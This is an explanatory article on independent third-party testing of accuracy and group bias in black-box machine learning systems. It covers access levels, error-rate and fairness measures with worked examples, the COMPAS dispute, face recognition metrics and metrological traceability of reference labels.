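# Third-party sign-off testing of bias and accuracy in black-box machine learning systems

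## What is a third-party sign-off test of a black-box system?

A third-party sign-off test is an outside body's measurement of how accurate a machine learning system is and how fairly it treats different groups of people. The result determines whether the system is accurate and fair enough to go into use. Machine learning systems work from patterns in example data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Lenders use them to score loan applications, employers use them to rank candidates, and police forces use them to match faces. Reading such a system's code reveals little about how often it errs, so testers have to run it on real cases and count the errors.

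A system is a black box to the tester when the tester can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model, its code or its training data. People also use the phrase for a model too complex for anyone to follow (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, 2024). The first meaning is the one that matters for sign-off, so even a short scoring formula is a black box if the supplier keeps it secret from the tester.

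In this kind of test, "bias" means a difference between groups of people in the system's error rates or outcomes. Measurement scientists also use the word for an error that always pushes a result in one direction, but "systematic error" is a clearer name for that.

### Who runs the test

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies tests by the tester's relationship to what is being tested. A first-party test is done by the supplier. A second-party test is done by someone with a user interest in the system, typically the buyer. A third-party test is done by a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the system.

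Whether a tester is a third party depends more on who controls it than on which organisation it nominally belongs to. A consultant who works on the supplier's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, and a consultant whom the buyer controls is doing second-party work. Independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so a laboratory can presumably take a supplier's fee and remain a third party, as long as the supplier has no say in how it tests or what it reports. ISO/IEC count regulators and consumer advocacy groups as second parties because they represent the interests of users. Policy writers use the term "third-party" more loosely. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* applied it to assessment by any organisation outside the developers or deployers.

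Suppliers have advantages in testing their own systems. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a review from the US telecommunications agency, notes that they already have the relevant material and that their internal methods were more mature than anything outsiders could then offer. It also warns that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) make the case for outside evaluators more fully in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, report MS 62 of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. They argue that staff inside a company work under its pressures, while an evaluator with no stake in the outcome can produce a result that other people will believe. In many regulated industries, certification or the law requires a third party. Outsiders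 may also have knowledge that nobody in the firm has, and so catch risks that the firm has overlooked.

Hiring an outside tester risks exposing sensitive records through careless handling or a security breach, according to MS 62. If the tester breaks legal or regulatory rules, the organisation that hired it may be liable and its reputation may suffer. To reduce these risks, Adel and colleagues suggest secure test environments, tight limits on data access, due diligence before the contract and regular oversight of the tester afterwards.

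This advice is sensible, though MS 62 gives no cases or figures to support it, and the last remedy needs care. A supplier can fairly inspect how a laboratory stores its data, but if it also supervises the method or the wording of the result, the test becomes first-party work again under the ISO/IEC definition. An independent laboratory may still lack competence, which is why there is accreditation, an authorised body's formal recognition that a laboratory can do a stated task.

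### Sign-off, development and research

In a sign-off test, the tester checks one fixed version of a system against a requirement set beforehand, and a person or institution then acts on the result. Developers, by contrast, test throughout development. They usually hold back part of their data, adjust the model's settings against one portion of it, and score the finished model on another portion that played no role in training. If the score is poor, they change something and try again.

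Research also differs from sign-off testing because no purchase or licence depends on the result. Academics also tend to get better access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that most academic evaluation has used models whose parameters, data and methods are openly available.

Not every outside audit of an AI company involves a test of this kind. In September 2026 the heads of leading US companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under the accord, an independent external auditor will assess whether each company's internal controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model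 safety'* (Stan, 2026). Auditing controls means examining how a company runs itself, which is separate from measuring how often a given system errs and for whom.

### How much the tester can get at

Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a program that flags claims as possibly fraudulent, and an outside laboratory has to test it first. (The case and its numbers are invented.) What the laboratory can learn depends on the access the supplier gives it, and Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

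With black-box access, the laboratory feeds in claims and reads off "flag" or "no flag". Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the confidence score behind each flag. White-box access lets the laboratory read the model's weights (the numbers set by training), trace its calculations and train it further to see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers the material surrounding the model: documents, source code, training data, deployment records and the supplier's own test results. It is separate from the other three kinds, so a laboratory might hold the whole training set but have no access to the model, or the other way round.

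Whether a test is black-box or grey-box depends partly on the product. If the fraud program shows every customer a score, the score is an output, so a black-box tester gets it too.

The meaning of "grey-box" varies, so a reader of a test report should check how the report uses it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs, prompts and other records of a deployed system, but not to the model's internals. In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026), it means knowledge of the client organisation and its industry, while the language model inside the application may stay completely closed. The scheme of Casper and colleagues would class much of this as black-box access plus some outside-the-box information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) combines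 access and information into one scale with three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

Suppliers have several reasons to offer testers only black-box access. It requires little of them, because the tester can use the system much as a customer would, and deeper access might leak the model or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues add that deeper access could also expose weak performance or careless risk management, which could harm the firm's reputation and perhaps its legal position. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions firms that put commercial delivery first or do not realise what risks their systems pose. It also explains that when nobody has specified what information a tester needs, a firm may fear sharing too much and weakening its own security.

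In practice, these motives have mostly kept outside access limited. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and some limited documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers granted more access, they usually did so through private contracts, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Both papers concern the most capable general-purpose models, so they are weaker evidence about suppliers of fraud or hiring software, but the same motives readily apply to those suppliers. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents it as the minimum for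 an informative audit, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The laboratory now runs 1,000 claims through the program. Investigators have established that 50 are fraudulent and 950 are honest. Each claim falls into one of four cells of a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
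| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the program flagged the claim. It carries no sense of good news, least of all for the claimant.

The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. The denominator for each rate is the total of its own column, and many misreadings of test results come from dividing by the wrong total.

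The program normally gives each claim a score, say from 0 to 100, and flags the claim if the score is above a decision threshold. The same program's error rates depend on where that threshold is set. The table assumes a threshold of 50. At 70, the program might flag only 30 of the fraudulent claims (60%) and 38 of the honest ones (4%). At 30, it might flag 47 of the fraudulent claims (94%) but also 285 of the honest ones (30%). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. A tester who sees only "flag" or "no flag", and cannot change the threshold, gets a single point on that curve.

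The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. It affects how many of the program's flags are correct. Of the 135 claims flagged here, only 40, about 30%, are fraudulent. If the program were used in an office where 20% of claims are fraudulent, and both its error rates stayed the same, it would flag 160 fraudulent and 80 honest claims per 1,000. Two-thirds of its flags would then be correct, even though the program itself had not improved.

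### From requirement to report

Those counts come from the middle of the process. The whole test runs as follows, with a question about bias as the example.

1. State the requirement. The agency decides that the false positive rates for claimants born in the country and claimants born abroad may differ by at most five percentage points. Those five points are the tolerance. MS 62 would class a check against such a user's need as validation, and a check that the software matches its functional specification as verification.

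2. Define the quantity. "Fair" has to become one exact quantity, the measurand: the difference between the two false positive rates, among this agency's claimants, at a threshold of 50, with the settings the agency will actually use.

3. Obtain reference answers. Investigators examine every claim in full without knowing what the program made of it. Their findings serve as the reference standard, the source of the answers that the test takes as correct. If the investigators are wrong about a claim, the test will be wrong about it too.

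4. Draw the sample. The laboratory picks 1,000 recent claims at random from the agency's files and keeps them from the supplier. In the order of work this comes before the investigators start, though the laboratory has to settle what will count as a correct answer first. Among the 950 honest claims, 700 turn out to come from people born in the country and 250 from people born abroad.

5. Run the system. The laboratory feeds in every claim, with the version and settings fixed, and stores every output. The program wrongly flags 56 of the 700 and 39 of the 250.

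6. Compute the result and its uncertainty. The false positive rates are 8.0% and 15.6%, a difference of 7.6 points. Another random draw of claims would have given a somewhat different figure, and Adel and colleagues, in their 2024 review, call a measurement without a stated uncertainty incomplete. For a rate *p* from *n* independent cases, the standard uncertainty from sampling is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 1.0 point for the larger group and 2.3 for the smaller. Squaring the two, adding them and taking the root gives 2.5 points for the difference. Doubled, for an interval of about 95%, that makes the result 7.6 ± 5.0 points, or anything from 2.6 to 12.6. Most of the doubt comes from the 250.

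7. Apply the decision rule. The tolerance of five points lies inside the interval, so the verdict depends on a rule that the parties must fix before the test. If the measured figure alone decides, the program fails. If the program fails only when the entire interval lies above the tolerance, it passes. The data are the same in both cases.

8. Report. Adel and colleagues recommend in MS 62 that a report begin with the purpose of the system and of the evaluation, define the scope and the functions under test, and then give results, conclusions and the main flaws to fix. NTIA regard disclosure of scope and method as critical, because without it nobody can compare one audit with another. Brundage and colleagues would add explicit assumptions and conditions of validity, and would have a finding lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. For the fraud program, a new version or a different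 threshold would be enough.

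## What exactly is measured when a report says "accurate" or "unbiased"?

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. A supplier's claim that a program is "95% accurate" can't be checked without more detail. In the benefits agency's test of 1,000 claims, the program flagged 40 fraudulent claims and passed 855 honest ones, so its accuracy was 89.5%. A program that never flagged anything would have been 95% accurate, because 950 of the claims were honest, but it would have caught no fraud.

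That 95% comes entirely from the rarity of fraud. In an office where 20% of claims are fraudulent, a program that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate. The agency's program would be 88% accurate there if its error rates stayed the same.

Accuracy also changes with the decision threshold, and it gives equal weight to a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged claimant. An agency may consider one worse than the other, so the last column below totals the errors with each missed fraud counted as ten wrong flags.

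| Threshold | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | Accuracy | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 285 | 71.2% | 315 |
| 50 | 10 | 95 | 89.5% | 195 |
| 70 | 20 | 38 | 94.2% | 238 |
| Never flag | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 500 |

Never flagging has the highest accuracy and the worst weighted total. The weight is open to dispute. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a paper on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, cites estimates that a missed reoffender should count between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. If the same range applied to the fraud program, the best of these thresholds would be 70 at the low end and 50 at the high end.

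Measured accuracy also depends on the people and conditions in the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the weight given to each age, the demographics of the people photographed, the image resolution and the age threshold. A shop checking whether customers are over 18 and a website checking whether users are over 13 might therefore need different products.

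A statement about accuracy becomes measurable once it specifies the quantity to measure as exactly as the agency did for fairness. Here the agency could measure the share of honest claims that the program flags and the share of fraudulent claims that it misses. It also has to decide what level of accuracy is good enough. Adel and colleagues give the example of a clinician, who may need greater accuracy than a less sensitive use would require.

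### Bias between groups and systematic error

"Unbiased" could mean free of systematic error or free of bias between groups, and a system can have one fault without the other. An age estimator that adds two years to everyone's age has a systematic error but no bias between men and women. If an estimator adds two years to every man's age and subtracts two from every woman's, its errors average zero in a sample with equal numbers of each, but they differ by four years between the groups.

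A test can have a systematic error of its own. If the laboratory's method made both false positive rates in the fraud test two points too high, the difference of 7.6 points between claimants born abroad and those born in the country would still be correct. An error that affected only one group's rate would distort the difference.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) also uses "bias" for differences in treatment that a system needs to do its job, and calls this bias "desired". A fraud-detection program, for example, would be useless if it didn't treat suspicious claims differently from ordinary ones.

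Leaving race and gender out of a system's inputs does not prove that it is unbiased, though suppliers sometimes use this as a defence. Adel and colleagues explain that a complex model can infer race with high precision from other data, mainly a person's neighbourhood and address. An outside tester therefore has to compare the system's outcomes for each group.

### The main measures of group bias

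A hypothetical hiring program decides which applicants get an interview. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 could do the job (a base rate of 50%), and in group B, 200 could (20%). In both groups, the program selects 80% of the applicants who could do the job (its true positive rate) and 10% of those who could not (its false positive rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
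| Able to do the job, invited | 400 | 160 |
| Able to do the job, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unable to do the job, invited | 50 | 80 |
| Unable to do the job, rejected | 450 | 720 |

Here a positive result favors the applicant, because it means an interview. In the table below, *s* is the share of a group that the program invites, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of invited people who can do the job.

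| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | *s*(A) − *s*(B) | 45% − 24% = 21 points |
| Impact ratio | *s*(B) / *s*(A) | 24 / 45 = 0.53 |
| Equal error rates | TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B) | 80% = 80% and 10% = 10% |
| Equal predictive value | PPV(A) = PPV(B) | 400/450 = 89% against 160/240 = 67% |

A rejected applicant from group B could point to the impact ratio, which is far below the 0.8 threshold in the US "four-fifths rule" for hiring. The supplier could answer that the chance of an interview is the same in both groups for qualified applicants, and also for unqualified ones. An employer might notice that a third of the invited applicants from group B cannot do the job. Accuracy further complicates the comparison because it is higher for group B (88%) than for group A (85%).

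Calibration within groups applies to scores instead of yes-or-no answers. If the program gives people a 70% chance of being able to do the job, then 70% of those people in each group should be able to do it. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = *s*, G = *g*) = *s*, where Y = 1 means that the person can do the job, S is the score and G is the group. Chouldechova uses a looser version, in which a given score must correspond to the same chance in both groups but need not equal that chance. This version suits scores that are not probabilities, such as scores from 1 to 10.

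Calibrated scores can still produce unequal predictive values between groups once someone applies a threshold. Suppose the program invites everyone with a score of 60% or 90%, and in both groups each score matches the share of people with that score who can do the job. If group A has 100 people at 60% and 300 at 90%, 330 of the 400 invited, or 82.5%, can do the job. If group B has 300 at 60% and 100 at 90%, 270 of the 400 can, or 67.5%.

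Names for these measures vary between reports. The ISO/IEC report uses "equalized odds" for what Chouldechova calls "error rate balance", and "demographic parity" for what she calls "statistical parity". "Equality of opportunity" usually means equal true positive rates only, and "predictive equality" means equal false positive rates only. A tester can avoid confusion by writing the formula in the report.

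### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The hiring program has equal error rates and unequal predictive values, and better engineering cannot simply remove the conflict. In a group of *n* people with base rate *p*, the program produces *n* × *p* × TPR true positives and *n* × (1 − *p*) × FPR false positives. The predictive value is therefore

PPV = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

Chouldechova rearranges this relationship as

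FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If the two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's.

If the employer requires a predictive value of 89% in both groups and keeps both true positive rates at 80%, the false positive rate in group B must fall to 2.5%. The program would then invite 180 people from group B instead of 240, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.53 to 0.40. If the employer instead requires equal invitation rates of 45%, the program must invite 450 people from group B. Only 200 people in that group can do the job, so the predictive value for group B could not exceed 44%.

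Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for true positives in both groups, and the same average score for true negatives in both groups. (True positives here are people who really have the property in question, whatever the system's output.)

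Let *y* be the average score of people who can do the job and *x* the average score of those who cannot, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who can do the job. Dividing by the size of the group gives *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, where *p* is the group's base rate, and so *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The one exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, because dividing by 1 − *y* is then impossible.

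Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result holds for any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. They also proved that if a system nearly meets all three conditions, either it must predict almost perfectly or the groups must have nearly equal base rates.

The size of the difference in base rates matters a great deal for sign-off. If 22% of group A and 20% of group B could do the job, the hiring program's error rates would give predictive values of 69% and 67%, and invitation rates of 25% and 24%. The program would then pass every measure in the table that is stated as a difference, given a tolerance of five points. With base rates of 50% and 20%, whoever sets the requirement has to choose which of those measures the program must pass.

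### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over such a choice concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS and documented it in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. It counted a medium or high score as a positive and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

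| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against black defendants because those who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores and co-authors found that COMPAS was well calibrated.

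Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had equal predictive values at the thresholds in dispute, but unequal error rates across the whole range. Critics had objected that ProPublica's threshold was too low, but when ProPublica counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

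The formula also shows that the difference in base rates can account for most of the gap. If black defendants had had the same predictive value and true positive rate as white defendants, their false positive rate would still have been about 38%, against 23%. The actual rate was 45%, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who were arrested again (72% against 52%). With equal predictive values, the false positive rates could have been equal only if COMPAS had flagged a smaller share of rearrested black defendants than of rearrested white defendants.

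Different measures matter to different people. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, Kleinberg and colleagues note, the judge has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. They do not recommend which condition to relax.

Even the accuracy of COMPAS depended on the definition. ProPublica wrote that the score correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, which is its predictive value. The table containing that figure also gives an accuracy of 65%. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right for 55% of defendants. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS correctly ranked the risk of pairs of defendants 63.6% of the time.

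### Choosing a measure for face recognition

Face recognition systems make two kinds of error, which correspond to those above. A system makes a false match when it treats photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it treats two photographs of one person as different people. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 calls for testers to report the differences and ratios between groups for both error rates, but does not prescribe a single fairness score.

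The standard also recommends the same threshold for every group. Some researchers have set a separate threshold for each group to maximise accuracy for that group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports such results for comparison with earlier work but warns that they make a system look fairer than it is. A border gate that uses one threshold for all travellers will not reproduce those results.

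Even with the threshold fixed, testers can rank systems differently depending on whether they compare groups by the ratio of their error rates or by the difference. Suppose one system has false match rates of 1 and 4 per 10,000 in two groups, and another has 20 and 30. The second system looks less biased by ratio (1.5 against 4), but the first looks less biased by difference (3 per 10,000 against 10).

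Measures of bias have more room to disagree when there are more groups. Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024) criticise measures that compare only the best and worst groups, because they leave out the groups in between. If four groups have error rates of 1, 1, 1 and 4 in one system and 1, 4, 4 and 4 in another, the best-to-worst comparison gives the same result for both. The Gini coefficient, which averages the differences between all pairs of groups and divides by twice the mean rate, is 0.43 for the first system and 0.23 for the second. This makes the second system look fairer, although three of its four groups have the higher error rate.

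No single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition, according to research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that Sanon described in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* in October 2026. Fime's paper, *When fairness metrics disagree: operational implications for face recognition systems*, evaluates 19 metrics under varied real-world conditions. It concludes that the right metric depends on the type of bias the tester is looking for, and offers a framework for choosing one.

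*Identifying and addressing bias in biometric systems* (Di Manno and Sanon, 2025), earlier work at Fime, describes a way to test the metrics themselves. Researchers deliberately biased a system by altering the samples from a chosen demographic group step by step, then checked whether each metric moved in line with the added bias. Metrics with an adjustable weight between security and convenience were less stable than metrics without one. The researchers proposed a new index without such a weight.

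Knowing how much bias was added is an advantage, because ordinary test data don't reveal the true amount. But the experiment favours metrics that respond linearly to the kinds of bias the researchers chose to inject, and one of the indexes they were judging was their own. Sanon works for Fime, which sells testing services and so has a commercial interest in showing that choosing a metric takes expertise. The disagreement between metrics does not depend on Fime's word, because the simple numbers above also show it. A separate paper, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), proposes an index of how far metrics contradict one another when applied to the same face recognition models.

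A laboratory that computes 19 metrics and then picks one to report could make many systems look acceptable. The parties should therefore choose the metric before the test, and the report should include each group's error rates so that readers can calculate the other metrics.

### Does the measure capture the harm?

A system can pass a test that uses a well-chosen measure and still do the harm that people were worried about. Researchers use the term construct validity for how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to represent. In the COMPAS case, the measure of reoffending was a new arrest.

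Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, but police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records would show base rates of 36% and 24%. A score calibrated to those records would rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, and a test that used the same records would not detect the error. ProPublica quotes a 2013 study of a rival score, which suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

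Brown (2026) raises a similar objection in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, pointing out that a highly accurate system is still inaccessible to people who cannot provide a usable sample or recover without help after a failure. A laboratory that calculates error rates only from usable photographs leaves these people out of the calculation.

Other harms happen after the system produces its answer. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he did not commit after face recognition software matched him to the suspect, and he spent 17 months in jail. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the US by March 2026, mostly of Black people. It describes the software's errors as one of several causes of such harms.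 A false match rate does not measure how much other evidence the police gathered before an arrest.

One reply is to work out how a measure translates into effects on people when a score is used in a particular way. Chouldechova accepts that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, but shows how to connect the two. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated high-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is then 12 months multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With the COMPAS gap of 21 points, that is about two and a half months. If a high score led to support instead of punishment, the same gap would mean more help for the group with the higher false positive rate.

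This answers part of the objection by giving the people who set the requirement a reason to choose one measure over another, though the calculation still relies on arrests as a record of who reoffended. A certificate that says "unbiased" claims more than any of these tests can support. Other people can check and dispute a more specific statement, such as that false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points when the outcome is arrest within two years.

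If a measure leaves out a known harm, the tester can measure another quantity as well. For Brown's example, this could be the share of blind users who complete an identity check without help, which a laboratory can measure by inviting blind people to try. For wrongful arrests, it could be the share of false matches that lead to an arrest, which would require police records as well as the software.

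## What are the system's answers compared with, and how far can that be traced?

In the benefits agency's test, the laboratory took the investigators' findings as correct, so its error rates can be only as reliable as those findings. A tester therefore has to ask where the reference answers came from and how reliable they are. For physical quantities, measurement science has an established way to address these questions, called traceability.

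A result has *metrological traceability* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each adding to the uncertainty, relates it to a reference. This definition comes from the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Calibration here means comparing an instrument with known values to learn how its readings relate to them, which differs from the calibration of risk scores.

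### A thermometer's chain

A thermocouple is a temperature sensor that produces a voltage. To convert voltages to degrees, someone has to expose it to known temperatures and record the voltage at each. Those temperatures come from the International Temperature Scale of 1990, the global framework for measuring temperature in kelvins. A factory would typically send its thermocouple to a calibration laboratory, which compares it with a more accurate thermometer that a national institute has calibrated.

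The uncertainty can only grow from one link to the next. Suppose the institute's work, the laboratory's work and the factory's own reading have standard uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 degrees. Combining these in the same way as the two groups' uncertainties in the fraud test gives about 0.46 degrees for the final reading.

Traceability can also be lost during use. High temperatures damage thermocouples, so their readings drift by an unknown amount. Adel and colleagues describe a thermocouple from NPL with a small piece of metal inside. The reading levels off while the metal melts, and because the melting temperature is known, the user can recalibrate the device in place.

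Many institutions maintain such chains. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues, 2024) counts 97 national metrology institutes in the agreement for recognising each other's calibrations. It also counts more than 11,000 accredited calibration laboratories and 65,000 accredited testing laboratories, all of which must maintain traceability under the written standard ISO/IEC 17025. However, JCGM warns that a traceable result can still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain mistakes.

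### The same chain in a machine learning test

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies the idea to medical AI. It treats the AI system as the instrument, with reference cases as the calibration standards, periodic re-evaluation as recalibration, and monitoring in use as a check for drift. A tester also has to ask what the reference cases are based on. For the fraud program, the full comparison would look like this.

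| Thermometer | Fraud test |
|---|---|
| Definition of the kelvin | Written definition of a fraudulent claim |
| Known temperatures, such as melting points | Claims whose status is beyond doubt |
| Reference thermometer with a certificate | Investigators with a measured error rate |
| Calibrated thermocouple | 1,000 labelled claims with a stated rate of wrong labels |
| Temperature reading with its uncertainty | False positive rate with its uncertainty |

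The third row is the most likely to be missing. If nobody has tested the investigators on claims whose status is already known, the result can be traced only to these investigators' judgment.

The definition in the first row can also change. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes relabelling the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs widely used to score image recognition. The team expected to write the guidelines before applying them, but had to revise definitions partway through because annotators kept finding cases the guidelines did not settle, such as whether a toy gun is a gun.

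Labels also differ from temperatures in that a temperature can be half a degree out, while a label such as "fraudulent" is either right or wrong. Metrologists call a property with no size or order a nominal property. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that neither the VIM nor the main international guide to measurement uncertainty covers the uncertainty of nominal properties. They propose giving a probability for each possible class, from which a reader can work out how uncertain the answer is.

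The vocabulary of metrology is starting to cover class labels. A draft of its fourth edition by JCGM (2023) has a new chapter on nominal properties and defines "examination traceability", a traceability chain for such labels. One of the draft's examples is the species of a fish, which a laboratory can trace through DNA to a database of authenticated specimens. Another is the calibration of a neural network that reads handwritten or printed characters. According to the draft, the metrological understanding of reliability for such labels is "not well established". A later draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote between April and July 2026, lists "examination uncertainty" among its terms instead.

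The reference answers in the fish example can be traced to a collection of authenticated specimens. A laboratory testing a fraud program has no such collection, so it has to build its own chain of traceability.

### Kinds of reference answer, from strongest to weakest

**Known by construction.** A laboratory that recruits and photographs volunteers knows which pictures show the same person. This knowledge depends on the laboratory's identity checks and record-keeping, and it will be wrong if someone misnames a file or a volunteer enrols twice under different names.

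Simulation gives the tester even more control. EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, describes MedalCare-XL, a set of 16,900 simulated electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) divided equally among eight classes, one healthy and seven with different diseases. The researchers chose which disease to simulate, so they did not need a doctor to diagnose it. EURAMET says the project provided traceability for the analysis of cardiovascular data for the first time.

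Simulated data may not resemble real patients' data. The project compared its simulated signals with a database of clinical recordings and found that the signals represented both healthy and diseased groups. Metrologists call a reference material commutable if it behaves like ordinary samples in a measurement. If simulated cases lack this property, they may be less useful than real cases labelled by a doctor, even though their own labels are perfect.

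A tester can compare some systems' answers with readings from a calibrated instrument, such as a thermometer for a program that estimates body temperature from a thermal image. Such readings are traceable in the full physical sense, but they are unreliable if the instrument has drifted or works better for some people than for others. EURAMET's *Combining machine learning and physiological modelling to generate cardiovascular reference data* (2025), a call for research, notes that photoplethysmography, an optical method of reading the pulse, can give results biased towards certain skin complexions. A tester who used such a device as the reference could find bias in a fair system or miss it in an unfair one.

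The system's answers can be compared with **a later recorded outcome**, such as whether a loan was repaid, which the tester can check without relying on anyone's opinion. The comparison can be traced back to whoever recorded the outcome, and the record reflects their blind spots, as arrest records did in the COMPAS dispute. The outcome is also often missing for people the system turned down. For example, a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

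For example, if the agency had investigated only the 135 claims that the fraud program flagged, it would have found 40 frauds and not known about the other 10, so the program would have appeared to catch every fraud.

**An expert panel** of specialists labels many medical images because nobody can open up the patient to check. The traceability of these labels depends on the specialists' training and on how well they agree. Agreement is easy to measure, but specialists with the same training can make the same mistake. Their labels are still usually better than an amateur's. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels when the categories are hard to tell apart.

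When ordinary annotators supply the labels, the answers can be traced back to the annotators' instructions and general knowledge. A majority vote reduces random slips but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that most annotators share. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from a sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and, on that evidence, changed the label to sidewinder.

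### TraCIM, the nearest existing model

PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, already supplies reference answers for some software. Its TraCIM service (Traceability for Computationally-Intensive Metrology) checks programs that fit shapes to measured points, for example to find a cylinder's diameter from points on its surface. *Online Validation of Metrological Software Using the TraCIM System* (Härtig, Müller and colleagues, 2015) explains how the service works.

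A customer who orders the basic test receives 44 sets of points over the internet, each representing a line, plane, circle, cylinder, cone or sphere. The customer uses their software to fit the shape to each set, then sends back the results and the largest error they claim for the software. PTB doesn't need to see the code. It compares the results with its own reference values and issues a certificate if every deviation is within the limit.

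PTB can produce the reference values by running trusted software on the points, or by choosing the answer first and generating points that lead to it. A second, independent program can then check each pair of data and answer. The reference values have a stated uncertainty, which the pass rule takes into account. PTB refuses to test against limits below 0.0001 millimetres for position and size, because with tighter limits it might fail software that works correctly. Under the service's rules, the institute that runs a test is liable for the test's correctness.

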